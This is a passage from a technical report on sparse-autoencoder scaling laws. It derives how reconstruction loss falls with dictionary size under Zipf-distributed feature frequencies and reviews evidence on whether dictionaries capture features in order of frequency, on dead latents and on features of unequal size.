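The constants change a great deal, however. With a million latents and $\lambda = 0$, 7.5% of the starting loss remains under the pure law and about 20% under the shifted one. If the most common feature appears on 10% of tokens under both laws, the millionth appears about once in 120 million tokens under the pure law and about once in 330,000 under the shifted one. The shape of the curve among the most common features can therefore affect whether a training set contains enough examples of a rare feature for premise 5 to be realistic.

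The derivation therefore predicts the exponent more reliably than the level of the loss. The examples below use the pure law because its constants are simple.

### Two worked examples

Set $\lambda = 0$, so that the loss is just the reconstruction error, and divide by the loss without any latents. The share that remains is

$$R(N) \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}.$$

If every feature is rare, this is nearly the same as the normalised error that researchers report for SAEs, because the variance of a feature with size 1 is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is then close to $p_i$.

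For $\alpha = 0.5$, $\zeta(1.5) \approx 2.61$ and the share is about $0.77\,N^{-0.5}$. For $\alpha = 0.18$, $\zeta(1.18) \approx 6.15$ and the share is about $0.90\,N^{-0.18}$.

| Latents | Loss remaining, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Loss remaining, $\alpha = 0.18$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.24% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.077% | 7.5% |

The constants are similar, so nearly all of the difference comes from the exponent. Halving a loss that follows a power law takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much of the resource, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) notes for scaling laws in general. Here the resource is the number of latents, so halving the loss takes 4 times as many for $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 47 times as many for $\alpha = 0.18$. Reducing the remaining loss to 1% takes about 5,900 latents in the first case and more than 70 billion in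 the second.

### Zipf exponents of one or less

The derivation so far requires a Zipf exponent $s = 1+\alpha$ greater than one. If $s \le 1$, the frequencies of infinitely many features have an infinite sum, so an SAE without latents would have infinite loss. A Zipf law with such an exponent can therefore hold only for a finite number of features, $M$.

This case matters because word counts often have Zipf exponents just below one. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) reports exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 for two collections of English text with vocabularies of about 33,000 and 50,000. When Michaud and colleagues ranked SAE latents by firing frequency, the frequencies fell even more slowly with rank.

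For $s < 1$, the sum of $i^{-s}$ up to rank $N$ is approximately $N^{1-s}/(1-s)$. The captured share of the loss is this sum divided by the same sum up to $M$, so the share that remains is

$$R(N) \approx 1 - \left(\frac{N}{M}\right)^{1-s}.$$

With $s = 0.7$ and ten million features, an SAE with a million latents captures the most common tenth of the features and leaves about 50% of the loss. For $s = 1$, the sum grows logarithmically, and the share of the loss that remains is about $\ln(M/N)/\ln M$. Each tenfold increase in latents then reduces this share by the same amount, about 14 percentage points when $M$ is ten million.

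Neither expression is a power law. With $s = 0.7$ and $M = 10^7$, the slope on log-log axes is about $-0.07$ between 10,000 and 100,000 latents and $-0.18$ between 100,000 and a million. A fit over one of these ranges would yield an exponent, but that exponent would depend on how close the dictionary size is to $M$ and would not correspond to any single tail exponent.

Enoch and Dohmatob found the same three cases in a simple language model that predicts each token from the one before. They forced the model through a bottleneck of $N$ random dimensions and calculated the extra loss compared with a model without the bottleneck. The vocabulary size corresponds to $M$. For $s > 1$, the extra loss falls as $N^{-(s-1)}$. For $s = 1$, it is proportional to $\ln(M/N)/\ln M$ as long as $N$ is much smaller than $M$. For $s < 1$, it barely falls until $N$ reaches a substantial fraction of $M$. The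 formula for SAEs behaves the same way, since $(N/M)^{1-s}$ is close to zero when $N$ is far below $M$.

A finite list with $s$ below one can also give a realistic number of active features without flattening the curve at the top. With $s = 0.7$, ten million features and the most common feature active on 10% of tokens, about 42 features are active on average, which is in the range of real SAEs.

### A finite list with an exponent above one

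Even when $\alpha$ is positive, the number of features may be finite. The tail then stops at $M$ and the integral has an upper limit:

$$\sum_{i=N+1}^{M} p_i \approx \frac{c}{\alpha}\left(N^{-\alpha} - M^{-\alpha}\right).$$

Zhao and Ren give the corresponding formula for a model in which training data reveals features one by one. The subtracted term barely matters while $N^{-\alpha}$ is much larger than $M^{-\alpha}$, and it brings the loss to zero when $N$ reaches $M$. On log-log axes the slope of the curve at $N$ is

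$$-\frac{\alpha}{1-(N/M)^{\alpha}},$$

which is always steeper than $-\alpha$ and becomes steeper as $N$ approaches $M$.

The table shows the share of the reconstruction error that remains for three Zipf exponents, with ten million features in each case.

| Latents | $s = 0.7$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 1.18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 88% | 41% | 13% |
| 100 thousand | 75% | 28% | 6.7% |
| 1 million | 50% | 14% | 2.7% |
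| 10 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For $s = 1.18$, an infinite list of features would give a slope of $-0.18$ at every dictionary size. With the finite list used here, the local slope is $-0.25$ at 10,000 latents, when the dictionary covers a thousandth of the features, and $-0.53$ at a million.

The effect is strongest for heavy tails. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the slope is within 10% of its limiting value when there are at least 121 times as many features as latents. If $\alpha = 0.18$, the ratio has to be at least about 610,000. For an SAE with a million latents, the slope would then give the exponent of the tail accurately only if the network had about 600 billion features.

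Fitted curves for real SAEs bend the other way, flattening towards a floor. Zaher and colleagues attribute this floor to the geometry of the activations and not just to a limited number of latents. A finite list of features alone therefore cannot explain the measured shape, but it could still affect the measured exponent. The floor flattens the curve while the end of the list steepens it, so over a modest range of widths the two effects could partly cancel, leaving a nearly straight line with a slope different from $-\alpha$.

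## Whether dictionaries capture features in order of frequency

The derivation assumes that an SAE with $N$ latents captures the $N$ most frequent features. For this to be true of real SAEs, the dictionary with the lowest loss must contain the most frequent features, training must find a dictionary close to that one, and the pattern must appear in SAEs that people have trained. Some of these conditions can hold while others fail. For instance, if training never learns the rare features, extra latents stop lowering the error even though a better dictionary exists.

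### When frequency order is optimal

When features are perpendicular, a short calculation gives the best order. But real features overlap, so a small dictionary might do better with latents that blend several of them. Peng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions even a small dictionary contains the most common features, and a larger one contains more of them. They call this the recovery principle.

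Their model writes each activation vector as a sum of "atoms", which are one-dimensional features with unit-length directions. Their main theorem, Theorem 2, has five conditions:

- Every vector contains exactly $K$ active atoms, and the SAE may use at most $K$ latents to rebuild it.
- The atoms need not be perpendicular, but no combination of up to $2K$ of them may nearly cancel out. The same holds for the SAE's own directions.
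- Whenever one atom is active, any other given atom is absent with probability at least $\rho$, a fixed positive number.
- The sizes of active atoms lie between 0 and 1, and their joint probability density stays between two positive constants, $c_-$ and $c_+$.
- The SAE's reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest error possible for its size.

Let $T(N) = \sum_{j>N} p_j$ be the total frequency of all atoms rarer than the $N$-th. The theorem states that an SAE with $N$ latents recovers every atom for which

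$$p_i \geq C\,T(N),$$

where $C$ depends on the accuracy demanded but not on the number of latents or atoms. Recovery means that a latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and, above some activation threshold, is active on nearly the same inputs.

Peng and colleagues use "most prevalent" to describe the atoms that occur most often, not those that contribute the most energy to the activations. Their density condition forces the mean squared size of every active atom to lie between $c_-/3$ and 1, so frequency and importance weight agree up to a constant factor. The theorem therefore doesn't cover features of very different sizes.

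The proof starts from a dictionary made of the $N$ most common atoms. This dictionary makes errors only on vectors that contain rarer atoms, and its average error is at most $K\,T(N)$. A nearly optimal SAE's average error can be larger by at most a constant factor. Missing atom $i$ causes an average error of at least a constant times $p_i$, so a nearly optimal SAE must capture atom $i$ if $p_i$ is large compared with $T(N)$. The difficult step is proving this lower bound, because many different sets of latents might together approximate the atom.

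With Zipf frequencies, $T(N)$ falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, so by the first part of this argument, the lowest achievable error falls at least that fast, even when features overlap. It might fall faster, because this is only an upper bound on the error.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the principle with someone who must describe the view from a window using a small vocabulary and few words per description. If the view is usually a tree beside a sidewalk, the single word "sidewalktree" would describe it briefly, but a tree on its own would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and another meaning that the sidewalk is missing. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more of the vocabulary and describe the lone tree in one word. The third condition matters here because merging the two words would lose nothing if trees never appeared without sidewalks.

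### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem guarantees far fewer features than the derivation needs. For Zipf frequencies with a long tail, $T(N)$ is about $p_1 N^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, and the condition becomes

$$i \leq \left(\frac{\alpha N^{\alpha}}{C}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

The number of most common features that the dictionary is guaranteed to capture grows only as $N^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. (Peng and colleagues write the Zipf exponent as $\alpha$, so in their notation this is $N^{1-1/\alpha}$.) The derivation assumes that a million latents capture the million most common features. Even with $C = 1$, which is more generous than their proof allows, the guarantee covers only the 63 most common when $\alpha = 0.5$ and only the single most common when $\alpha = 0.18$.

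Peng and colleagues think their bound is loose. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on synthetic data with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms active at a time. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. The number of active latents had to be close to eight, but didn't have to match it exactly.

Their Theorem 3 deals with features that never appear alone. Atoms come in families of one parent and two children, like "pet" with "dog" and "cat", and whenever a family is active, so are the parent and exactly one child. This breaks the third condition above, since a child is never active without its parent. In its place, Theorem 3 requires that each active family can occur without any other given family, and that each child has at least a fixed chance of being the active one. The sizes must satisfy the same density condition as before. With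 $p_i$ now the frequency of family $i$, the SAE recovers all three members when

$$p_i \geq C\,T(\lfloor N/3 \rfloor),$$

where $T$ adds up the frequencies of the remaining families. The division by three is there because each family needs three latents.

This guarantee covers which inputs activate each latent, not the latent's direction. An SAE can add part of the child feature's size to the parent latent's activation and subtract a matching amount of the parent's direction from the child latent's direction. This changes neither the reconstruction nor which inputs activate each latent. Dorrell's result that an optimal SAE has no such nested latents doesn't conflict with the theorem, because it concerns an L1 penalty, whereas Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents and don't penalize their activations.

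### Tests on two embedding models

Nobody knows the true atoms of a real model, so Peng and colleagues tested consequences of the theory. They used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors.

If every SAE captured exactly the most frequent features, each latent in a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one across SAEs and counted a match when the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. Of the latents in the SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% had a match at all five larger sizes for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the other model. Both rates are well below 100%, but far higher than they would be if larger SAEs replaced broad latents with ever narrower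 ones.

Some of the shortfall comes from chance in training. When Peng and colleagues trained two Gemini SAEs of size 4,096 that differed only in random seed, 87% of the latents matched. At size 32,768, only 54% did, not much more than the 48% that had matches at both larger sizes.

Checking whether the latents that persist are the common ones tests frequency order more directly. At SAE sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent had a 0.80 to 0.92 probability of being active more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one. Peng and colleagues counted a latent as active only when its activation exceeded the median positive activation in its SAE. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

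The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that occur often in both. Across five training sets, some of which overlapped, pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Again, latents common in both sets of texts were more likely to match. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, matched at most 15% of directions, and usually none.

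Earlier studies found that a broad latent in a small SAE often "splits" into narrower ones in a larger SAE. The third prediction, implied by Theorem 3, is that the broad latent should come back once the dictionary is large enough for the whole family of features. With room for one latent, the best choice for the pet family is a blend of all three directions, which is active for every pet. With room for two, separate latents for "pet and dog" and "pet and cat" are better, so no latent is active for all pets. With room for three, the whole family fits and the general latent returns.

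Peng and colleagues found this pattern in the latents for words beginning with "a". The table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active on words with each of four beginnings.

| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

But the number of active latents $k$ also differed, from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues used $k = 128$ at every size they compared, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. If so, a small $k$ disturbs frequency order more than a small dictionary does.

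These tests support a loose form of frequency order, in which common features tend to enter the dictionary early and stay there. They don't show that the $N$-th latent captures the $N$-th most common feature. They also used vectors for whole texts, while most SAE scaling curves come from vectors for individual tokens.

### Limits from training data

An SAE can learn a feature only if the feature occurs in its training data. As in Hutter's model of learning, a feature with frequency $p$ is absent from $U$ independent samples with probability

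$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}.$$

A feature that should occur once on average is missing 37% of the time, and one that should occur three times is missing 5% of the time. Koriagin and colleagues use this formula to motivate their study, but they point out that activations from the same text are correlated. A feature tied to a topic may appear hundreds of times in one document and in no other, so finding it takes more data than the formula implies.

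One experiment tested the effect by varying the number of different activations separately from the number of training steps. Each SAE trained on 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations in total, but these could be repeats from a much smaller stored set. Repetition trains the SAE further on the features in the set but cannot add features that are absent.

A larger dictionary barely helped when there was too little data. In runs of 128 million activations, going from 16 thousand to 64 thousand latents raised the explained variance from 0.639 to 0.665 when every activation was new. When the SAEs trained on the same one million activations 128 times, the larger dictionary raised it only from 0.580 to 0.586. A researcher who measured the width exponent on the smaller set would conclude that dictionary size hardly matters.

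At the largest training budget, Koriagin and colleagues looked for the number of unique activations beyond which adding more helped little. The smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance had 20 million activations for a dictionary of 16 thousand latents and 160 million for one of 128 thousand. The number of activations needed therefore grew about as fast as the dictionary, at roughly 1,200 per latent.

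If dictionaries capture features in order of frequency, the amount of data needed to cover the first $N$ features should grow as $N^{1+\alpha}$, by the same reasoning as in the quantization model. A dictionary eight times as wide would then need about 12 times the data if $\alpha = 0.18$ and 23 times if $\alpha = 0.5$. The measured factor is 8, but each tested set was twice the size of the next smaller one, so the true factor could be from 4 to 16. This range fits the smaller $\alpha$ better. The comparison is rough, however, because an SAE can come within 0.005 of the best result without having learned its rarest features.

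Rare features also train more slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average gradient on a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is active, at least for a feature that doesn't interact with others. If one such feature is a thousand times rarer than another, its average gradient is a thousand times smaller. The paper proposes an update rule that divides out this factor. On synthetic data with 16,384 features and as many latents, the rule and a modified encoder together recovered features better than standard training, with fewer updates.

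An SAE that has learned the common features but not the rare ones may have run out of latents, as the derivation assumes, or it may need more training. These two cases look the same in a single SAE, which complicates the evidence for frequency order. The difference matters for the scaling law because, if the SAE needs more training, the loss depends on the length of training and not on $N$.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a dictionary captures features in order of frequency, because rare features contribute so little to it. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) makes this point with synthetic Zipf-distributed data and proposes an alternative error that weights every feature equally. Computing this error requires knowing the true features, so it can't be used directly on a language model.

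### Dead latents

Training can leave many of an SAE's latents dead. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of the latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The total number of latents grew 32-fold from the smallest SAE to the largest, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold, from about 1 million to about 12 million.

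A gap like this changes the measured exponent. If the loss falls as a power $\alpha$ of the number of live latents, a fit against nominal size over this range would give an exponent of about $0.7\alpha$, so a true exponent of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. The distortion is much smaller with training methods like those of Gao and colleagues, which leave few latents dead.

Some latents classed as dead may still work. Templeton and colleagues classed a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A working latent for a feature that occurs once in 12 million tokens would have a 43% chance of staying inactive in such a sample. This matters most for the largest SAE, which should have many latents this rare if dictionaries capture features in order of frequency.

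### Features that may be too rare to find

In Anthropic's July 2024 research updates, Chris Olah suggests that SAEs may be unable to find most features. The largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude also has information about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about street intersections. Olah estimates that there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which implies at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, all of them correspondingly rarer. Networks may also have features for individual memorised passages. He compares these unseen features to dark matter in astronomy and thinks that, without much more efficient methods, it may be "effectively impossible" to find features below a certain frequency.

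The amount of computation required supports his worry. To find a hundred times as many features, an SAE would need a hundred times as many latents and, by the argument above, at least a hundred times as much data. Computation grows with the product of the two, so the SAE would need at least 10,000 times as much, and about 23,000 times as much if $\alpha = 0.18$.

The number of missing features is much less certain. Olah's estimate assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each place it knows, but Claude could know a coffee shop without having a feature for it, because a model can also represent a place by combining more general features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify with just two features, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state.

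If the dark matter exists, it doesn't contradict the derivation, which assumes an endless tail of rare features. But researchers could then observe the power law only over the part of the tail that training can reach, and the Zipf exponent might be different further out.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues also made the most direct observation of frequency order in a large language model. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They preferred concepts that had a single unambiguous name and that together covered a wide range of frequencies. To test whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, they gave Claude a short phrase ending in the concept's name and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and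 a human judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared as a separate word in text similar to the training data.

Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones did not. Larger SAEs covered rarer concepts. In each of the three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three SAEs' curves of coverage against frequency roughly coincided. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live latents.

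The rule also gives a rough estimate of $\alpha$, if word counts stand in for feature frequencies. An SAE that captures the $N$ most frequent features has its threshold at $p_N$, which falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a threshold that falls as $1/N$ corresponds to $\alpha$ near zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the curve for the largest SAE would be shifted by a factor of 3.4 relative to the smallest, which should be visible. With $\alpha = 0.18$, the shift would be a factor of about 1.55, which could easily go unnoticed because the curves coincide only roughly. Their rough agreement therefore favours a small $\alpha$ but doesn't determine its value.

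Michaud and colleagues cite this result as agreeing with their model. The overall pattern does agree, but concepts went from covered to missing gradually, whereas strict frequency order predicts a sharp cutoff. Errors in the frequency counts may explain some of this difference. For example, the count for the metal lead may include uses of the verb "lead".

The experiment's results may also reflect the order in which Claude learned features, not only the order in which the SAEs captured them. Claude and the SAEs learned from very similar mixtures of text, so a rare concept may lack a latent because Claude never formed a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. In one case they could show that Claude had the knowledge. It could list all of London's boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them.

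### New latents and finer versions of old ones

Frequency order also implies that the extra latents in a larger SAE should capture features that the smaller one missed. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes in their two larger SAEs that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. But they also found extra latents that split a feature the smaller SAE had already captured. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

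In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask measured how common each case is. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from one SAE into another. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one should lower the reconstruction error if the latent carries new information, and raise it if the latent repeats what the smaller SAE already has, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice.

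Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents by adding each latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one individually. The result depended strongly on how closely the latent resembled its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity to that neighbour was at most 0.7.

| Latents from the larger SAE | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
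|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing latent | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents responded to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE responded to words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.35.

Under strict frequency order, doubling the dictionary from 768 latents to 1,536 would give 768 familiar latents and 768 novel ones. The larger dictionary actually had 657 novel latents, about 86% of the expected number. Across all their experiments, Bussmann and Leask put the novel share lower, at about 35% of the larger SAE's latents. For a doubling in size, that would be about 70% of the number expected under frequency order. Most of the added capacity seems to go to new information, but a substantial part does not.

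The novel latents also account for only part of the improvement. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, while the error of the full larger SAE was 18% lower. The rest of the gain must come from improved versions of existing latents and from how the latents work together, neither of which is in the derivation.

The threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, as Bussmann and Leask say. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) had to use 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Neither study measured whether the novel latents were rarer than the old ones, so the stitching results show that larger SAEs add new features, but not in what order they add them.

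Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger SAEs that each resembled several latents in the smaller one. They explain this with a dataset of shapes in three forms and three colours. Six latents, one for each form and one for each colour, are enough to describe every shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", describe the same shapes with only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours them.

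In such cases frequency order is no longer optimal. Suppose that coloured shapes appear on 1% of tokens and that each active latent adds $\lambda = 0.1$ to the loss. Replacing the six latents with nine lowers the loss by 0.1 on 1% of tokens, which averages about 0.00033 per token for each of the three extra latents. A latent for a new feature of frequency $p$ lowers the average loss by $0.9p$. Once the most common feature still missing is rarer than about one token in 2,700, using the three latents for combinations lowers the loss more. The recovery principle avoids this problem because it sets a fixed limit on active latents and gives no reward for using fewer.

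## Features of unequal importance

A perfectly trained SAE should capture the most frequent features first only if missing an active feature adds the same reconstruction error whichever feature it is. In the basic derivation, Michaud and colleagues ensure this by giving every feature a size of 1 whenever it is active. Real features almost certainly differ in size, and the error from missing a feature is proportional to the square of its size, so missing one three times as large adds nine times as much error.

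### Importance weights

Let $m_i$ be the mean squared size of feature $i$ on the tokens where it is active. An SAE without a latent for this feature makes an average squared error of $m_i$ on those tokens and none on the others. Averaged over all tokens, the cost of missing the feature is its importance weight:

$$w_i = p_i\,m_i.$$

If the size of an active feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $m_i = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$. A feature whose size varies therefore weighs more than a feature of constant size with the same mean.

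If the other premises hold and there is no sparsity penalty, the loss is the sum of the weights of the missing features. Replacing a captured feature with a missing one of larger weight always lowers this sum, so the best dictionary of $N$ latents contains the $N$ features with the largest weights. A feature of size 3 that is active on 0.2% of tokens has a weight of 0.018, so it ranks above a feature of size 1 that is active on 1% of tokens, which has a weight of 0.010.

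The effect on the exponent depends on how size and frequency are related. Except where a source is named, the calculations below are elementary ones made for this report.

### When size changes with frequency

Suppose that $m_i$ falls with frequency rank as $i^{-\delta}$. A negative $\delta$ means that rarer features are larger. The weights then fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha+\delta)}$, and the same integral as before gives

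$$L(N) \approx \frac{w_1}{\alpha+\delta}\,N^{-(\alpha+\delta)},$$

provided that $\alpha+\delta$ is positive. The exponent of the loss is now $\alpha+\delta$ instead of $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 0.8 if $\delta = 0.3$ and 0.2 if $\delta = -0.3$. The table shows the share of the starting loss that remains.

| Latents | $\delta = -0.3$ | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 2.4% | 0.26% |
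| 10,000 | 14% | 0.77% | 0.042% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6% | 0.077% | 0.001% |

Halving the loss takes 32 times as many latents in the left column, 4 times as many in the middle column and 2.4 times as many in the right column.

These differences come from a mild trend in feature size. With $\delta = 0.3$, the typical size of a feature falls as $i^{-0.15}$, so the millionth feature is about an eighth as large as the first, while its frequency is a billion times lower. The trend in size would be hard to notice in a list of features, but it raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.8.

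The weights fall with rank in all three columns, so the SAE still captures features in order of frequency. Evidence of this order therefore doesn't establish that the exponent is $\alpha$.

If $\alpha+\delta$ is zero or negative, the earlier formulas for Zipf exponents of one or less apply, with $1+\alpha+\delta$ in place of $s$. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) has a similar boundary. It models data as combinations of hidden features whose variances fall as a power of their rank, with separate regimes for exponents above and below 1. The variance of a rare feature is almost equal to $w_i$, so an exponent of 1 in that paper corresponds to $\alpha+\delta = 0$ here.

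If every feature size $m_i$ lies between two positive constants, sizes cannot follow a power-law trend at all ranks. The loss then lies between those constants times the total frequency of the features beyond rank $N$, so its exponent approaches $\alpha$ as $N$ grows, however the sizes vary with rank.

Over the range of widths that researchers can test, however, even a small change in $m_i$ affects the slope. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $m_i$ is 1.5 times as large for features up to rank 128,000 as for all rarer ones, the slope between SAEs with 16,000 and 128,000 latents would be about $-0.63$ instead of $-0.5$.

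The synthetic benchmark *SynthSAEBench* uses a change of about this size. The average size of its 16,384 features falls linearly from 5.0 for the most common to 4.0 for the rarest, so $m_i$ falls by a factor of about 1.5 while frequency falls by a factor of 800. These values are design choices rather than measurements of a language model.

### When size is unrelated to frequency

Now suppose that features differ in size but that size has nothing to do with frequency. Each feature's $m$ is then an independent draw from one distribution. A feature of rank $i$ has a weight above a threshold $t$ when $c\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}m > t$, which means that its rank is below $(cm/t)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. Averaging this limit over the distribution of $m$ gives the expected number of features above the threshold:

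$$n(t) \approx \left(\frac{c}{t}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)} K, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}\!\left[m^{1/(1+\alpha)}\right].$$

An SAE with $N$ latents captures features down to the threshold at which $n(t) = N$. Solving for $t$ shows that the $N$-th largest weight is about $c\,K^{1+\alpha}N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Adding up the smaller weights gives

$$L(N) \approx \frac{c}{\alpha}\,K^{1+\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent is still $\alpha$, and the distribution of sizes affects only the constant. The factor $K^{1+\alpha}$ is never larger than the average of $m$, so for a given average, unequal sizes make the loss lower. For example, suppose 90% of features have $m = 0.1$ and 10% have $m = 9.1$, so the average is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss at any large $N$ is half what it would be if every feature had $m = 1$, because the SAE can use its latents for the large features and leave out many of the small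 ones.

This result requires $K$ to be finite, which is a weak condition. Any distribution of $m$ with an upper limit satisfies it. For $\alpha = 0.5$, it fails only if roughly 1% of features have an $m$ above a thousand, 0.01% have an $m$ above a million, and so on without end.

When features differ in size, the SAE doesn't capture them strictly in order of frequency. In the example, it captures a large feature even when that feature is 91 times rarer than the rarest small feature in the dictionary. A plot of the share of features captured against frequency would therefore show a gradual decline instead of a sharp cutoff. Templeton and colleagues saw such a decline when they looked for latents for named concepts, and differences in size are one possible reason. As the SAE grew, the frequencies at which the decline begins and ends would both still fall at the same rate as under equal importance.

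The predicted exponent therefore requires that feature size have no trend with frequency, but not that all sizes be exactly equal. If sizes vary at random around a trend of $i^{-\delta}$, the exponent is $\alpha+\delta$, provided the random part meets a similar condition.

### Features too weak for a latent

A sparsity penalty sets a minimum size for the features that an autoencoder benefits from representing. If a feature always has size $a$ when active, then under an L0 penalty, giving it a latent reduces the squared error by $a^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the loss on each token where it is active. The latent therefore lowers the loss only if $a^2 > \lambda$. Both terms scale with the feature's frequency, so frequency doesn't affect this condition. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a feature of size 0.3 raises the loss even if the feature is active on every tenth token, while a latent for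 a feature of size 1 lowers the loss even if the feature appears once in ten million tokens, as long as a latent is available. The earlier assumption that $\lambda < 1$ is the same condition for features of size 1.

An L1 penalty has a lower threshold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a proof that, when the SAE's directions are perpendicular, the best activation for a feature of size $a$ is

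$$z = \max(a - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

A feature smaller than $\lambda/2$ therefore gets no activation. For a larger feature, substituting this value into the loss shows that a latent reduces the loss by $(a-\lambda/2)^2$ on each active token. The best order then ranks features by $p_i(a_i-\lambda/2)^2$ under an L1 penalty and by $p_i(a_i^2-\lambda)$ under an L0 penalty. Both rankings favour large features more than ranking by $w_i$ does.

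If feature size also falls with rank, the threshold limits how many latents are useful. Suppose the most common feature has size 1, with $\delta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Under an L0 penalty, only about the first 2,150 features reduce the loss when given a latent, so a larger dictionary brings no improvement. Under an L1 penalty, the limit is about 470 million.

Weak features that never get a latent leave an error that a larger dictionary can't remove, so they could contribute to the loss floor. But because they are weak, each one adds at most $\lambda$ to the reconstruction error on each token where it is active under an L0 penalty, and at most $\lambda^2/4$ under an L1 penalty. If the average squared size of active features is 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the floor in the reconstruction error is at most 10% of the starting error for L0 and 0.25% for L1, even with shrinkage included. The floor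 could be higher if $\lambda$ is large compared with the squared sizes of real features, which nobody has measured independently of an SAE.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they can still miss weak features when stronger ones take up the $k$ active latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* also covers the extreme case of random variation spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular directions. The share of it that $k$ active latents can capture is at most of order $k \log n / n$. This goes to zero as $n$ grows, and as before, widening the dictionary doesn't help.

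A feature's size can also vary from token to token, in which case an SAE may capture its strong occurrences and miss its weak ones. *SynthSAEBench* includes an experiment that raised the standard deviation of every feature's size from 0.5 to 10, with 25 latents active on average. For every type of SAE, explained variance fell and the latents became less accurate at indicating when their features were present. This is probably because a weak occurrence is hard to distinguish from the interference of other features with overlapping directions. The derivation ignores this difficulty by assuming that a latent captures its feature completely.

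### A logarithmic correction in the quantization model

In an appendix to the original quantization model paper, Michaud and colleagues also drop the assumption that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount. They suppose instead that each quantum predicts one particular token, and that a network without the quantum can only predict that token from overall token frequencies. The loss on samples that use quantum $k$ is then $-\log p_k$ before the network learns it and zero afterwards, so rarer quanta lower the loss more each time the network uses them.

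After $n$ quanta, the expected loss is

$$L_n \approx \frac{1+\alpha+\alpha\log\zeta(1+\alpha)}{\alpha^2\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,n^{-\alpha} + \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,n^{-\alpha}\log n.$$

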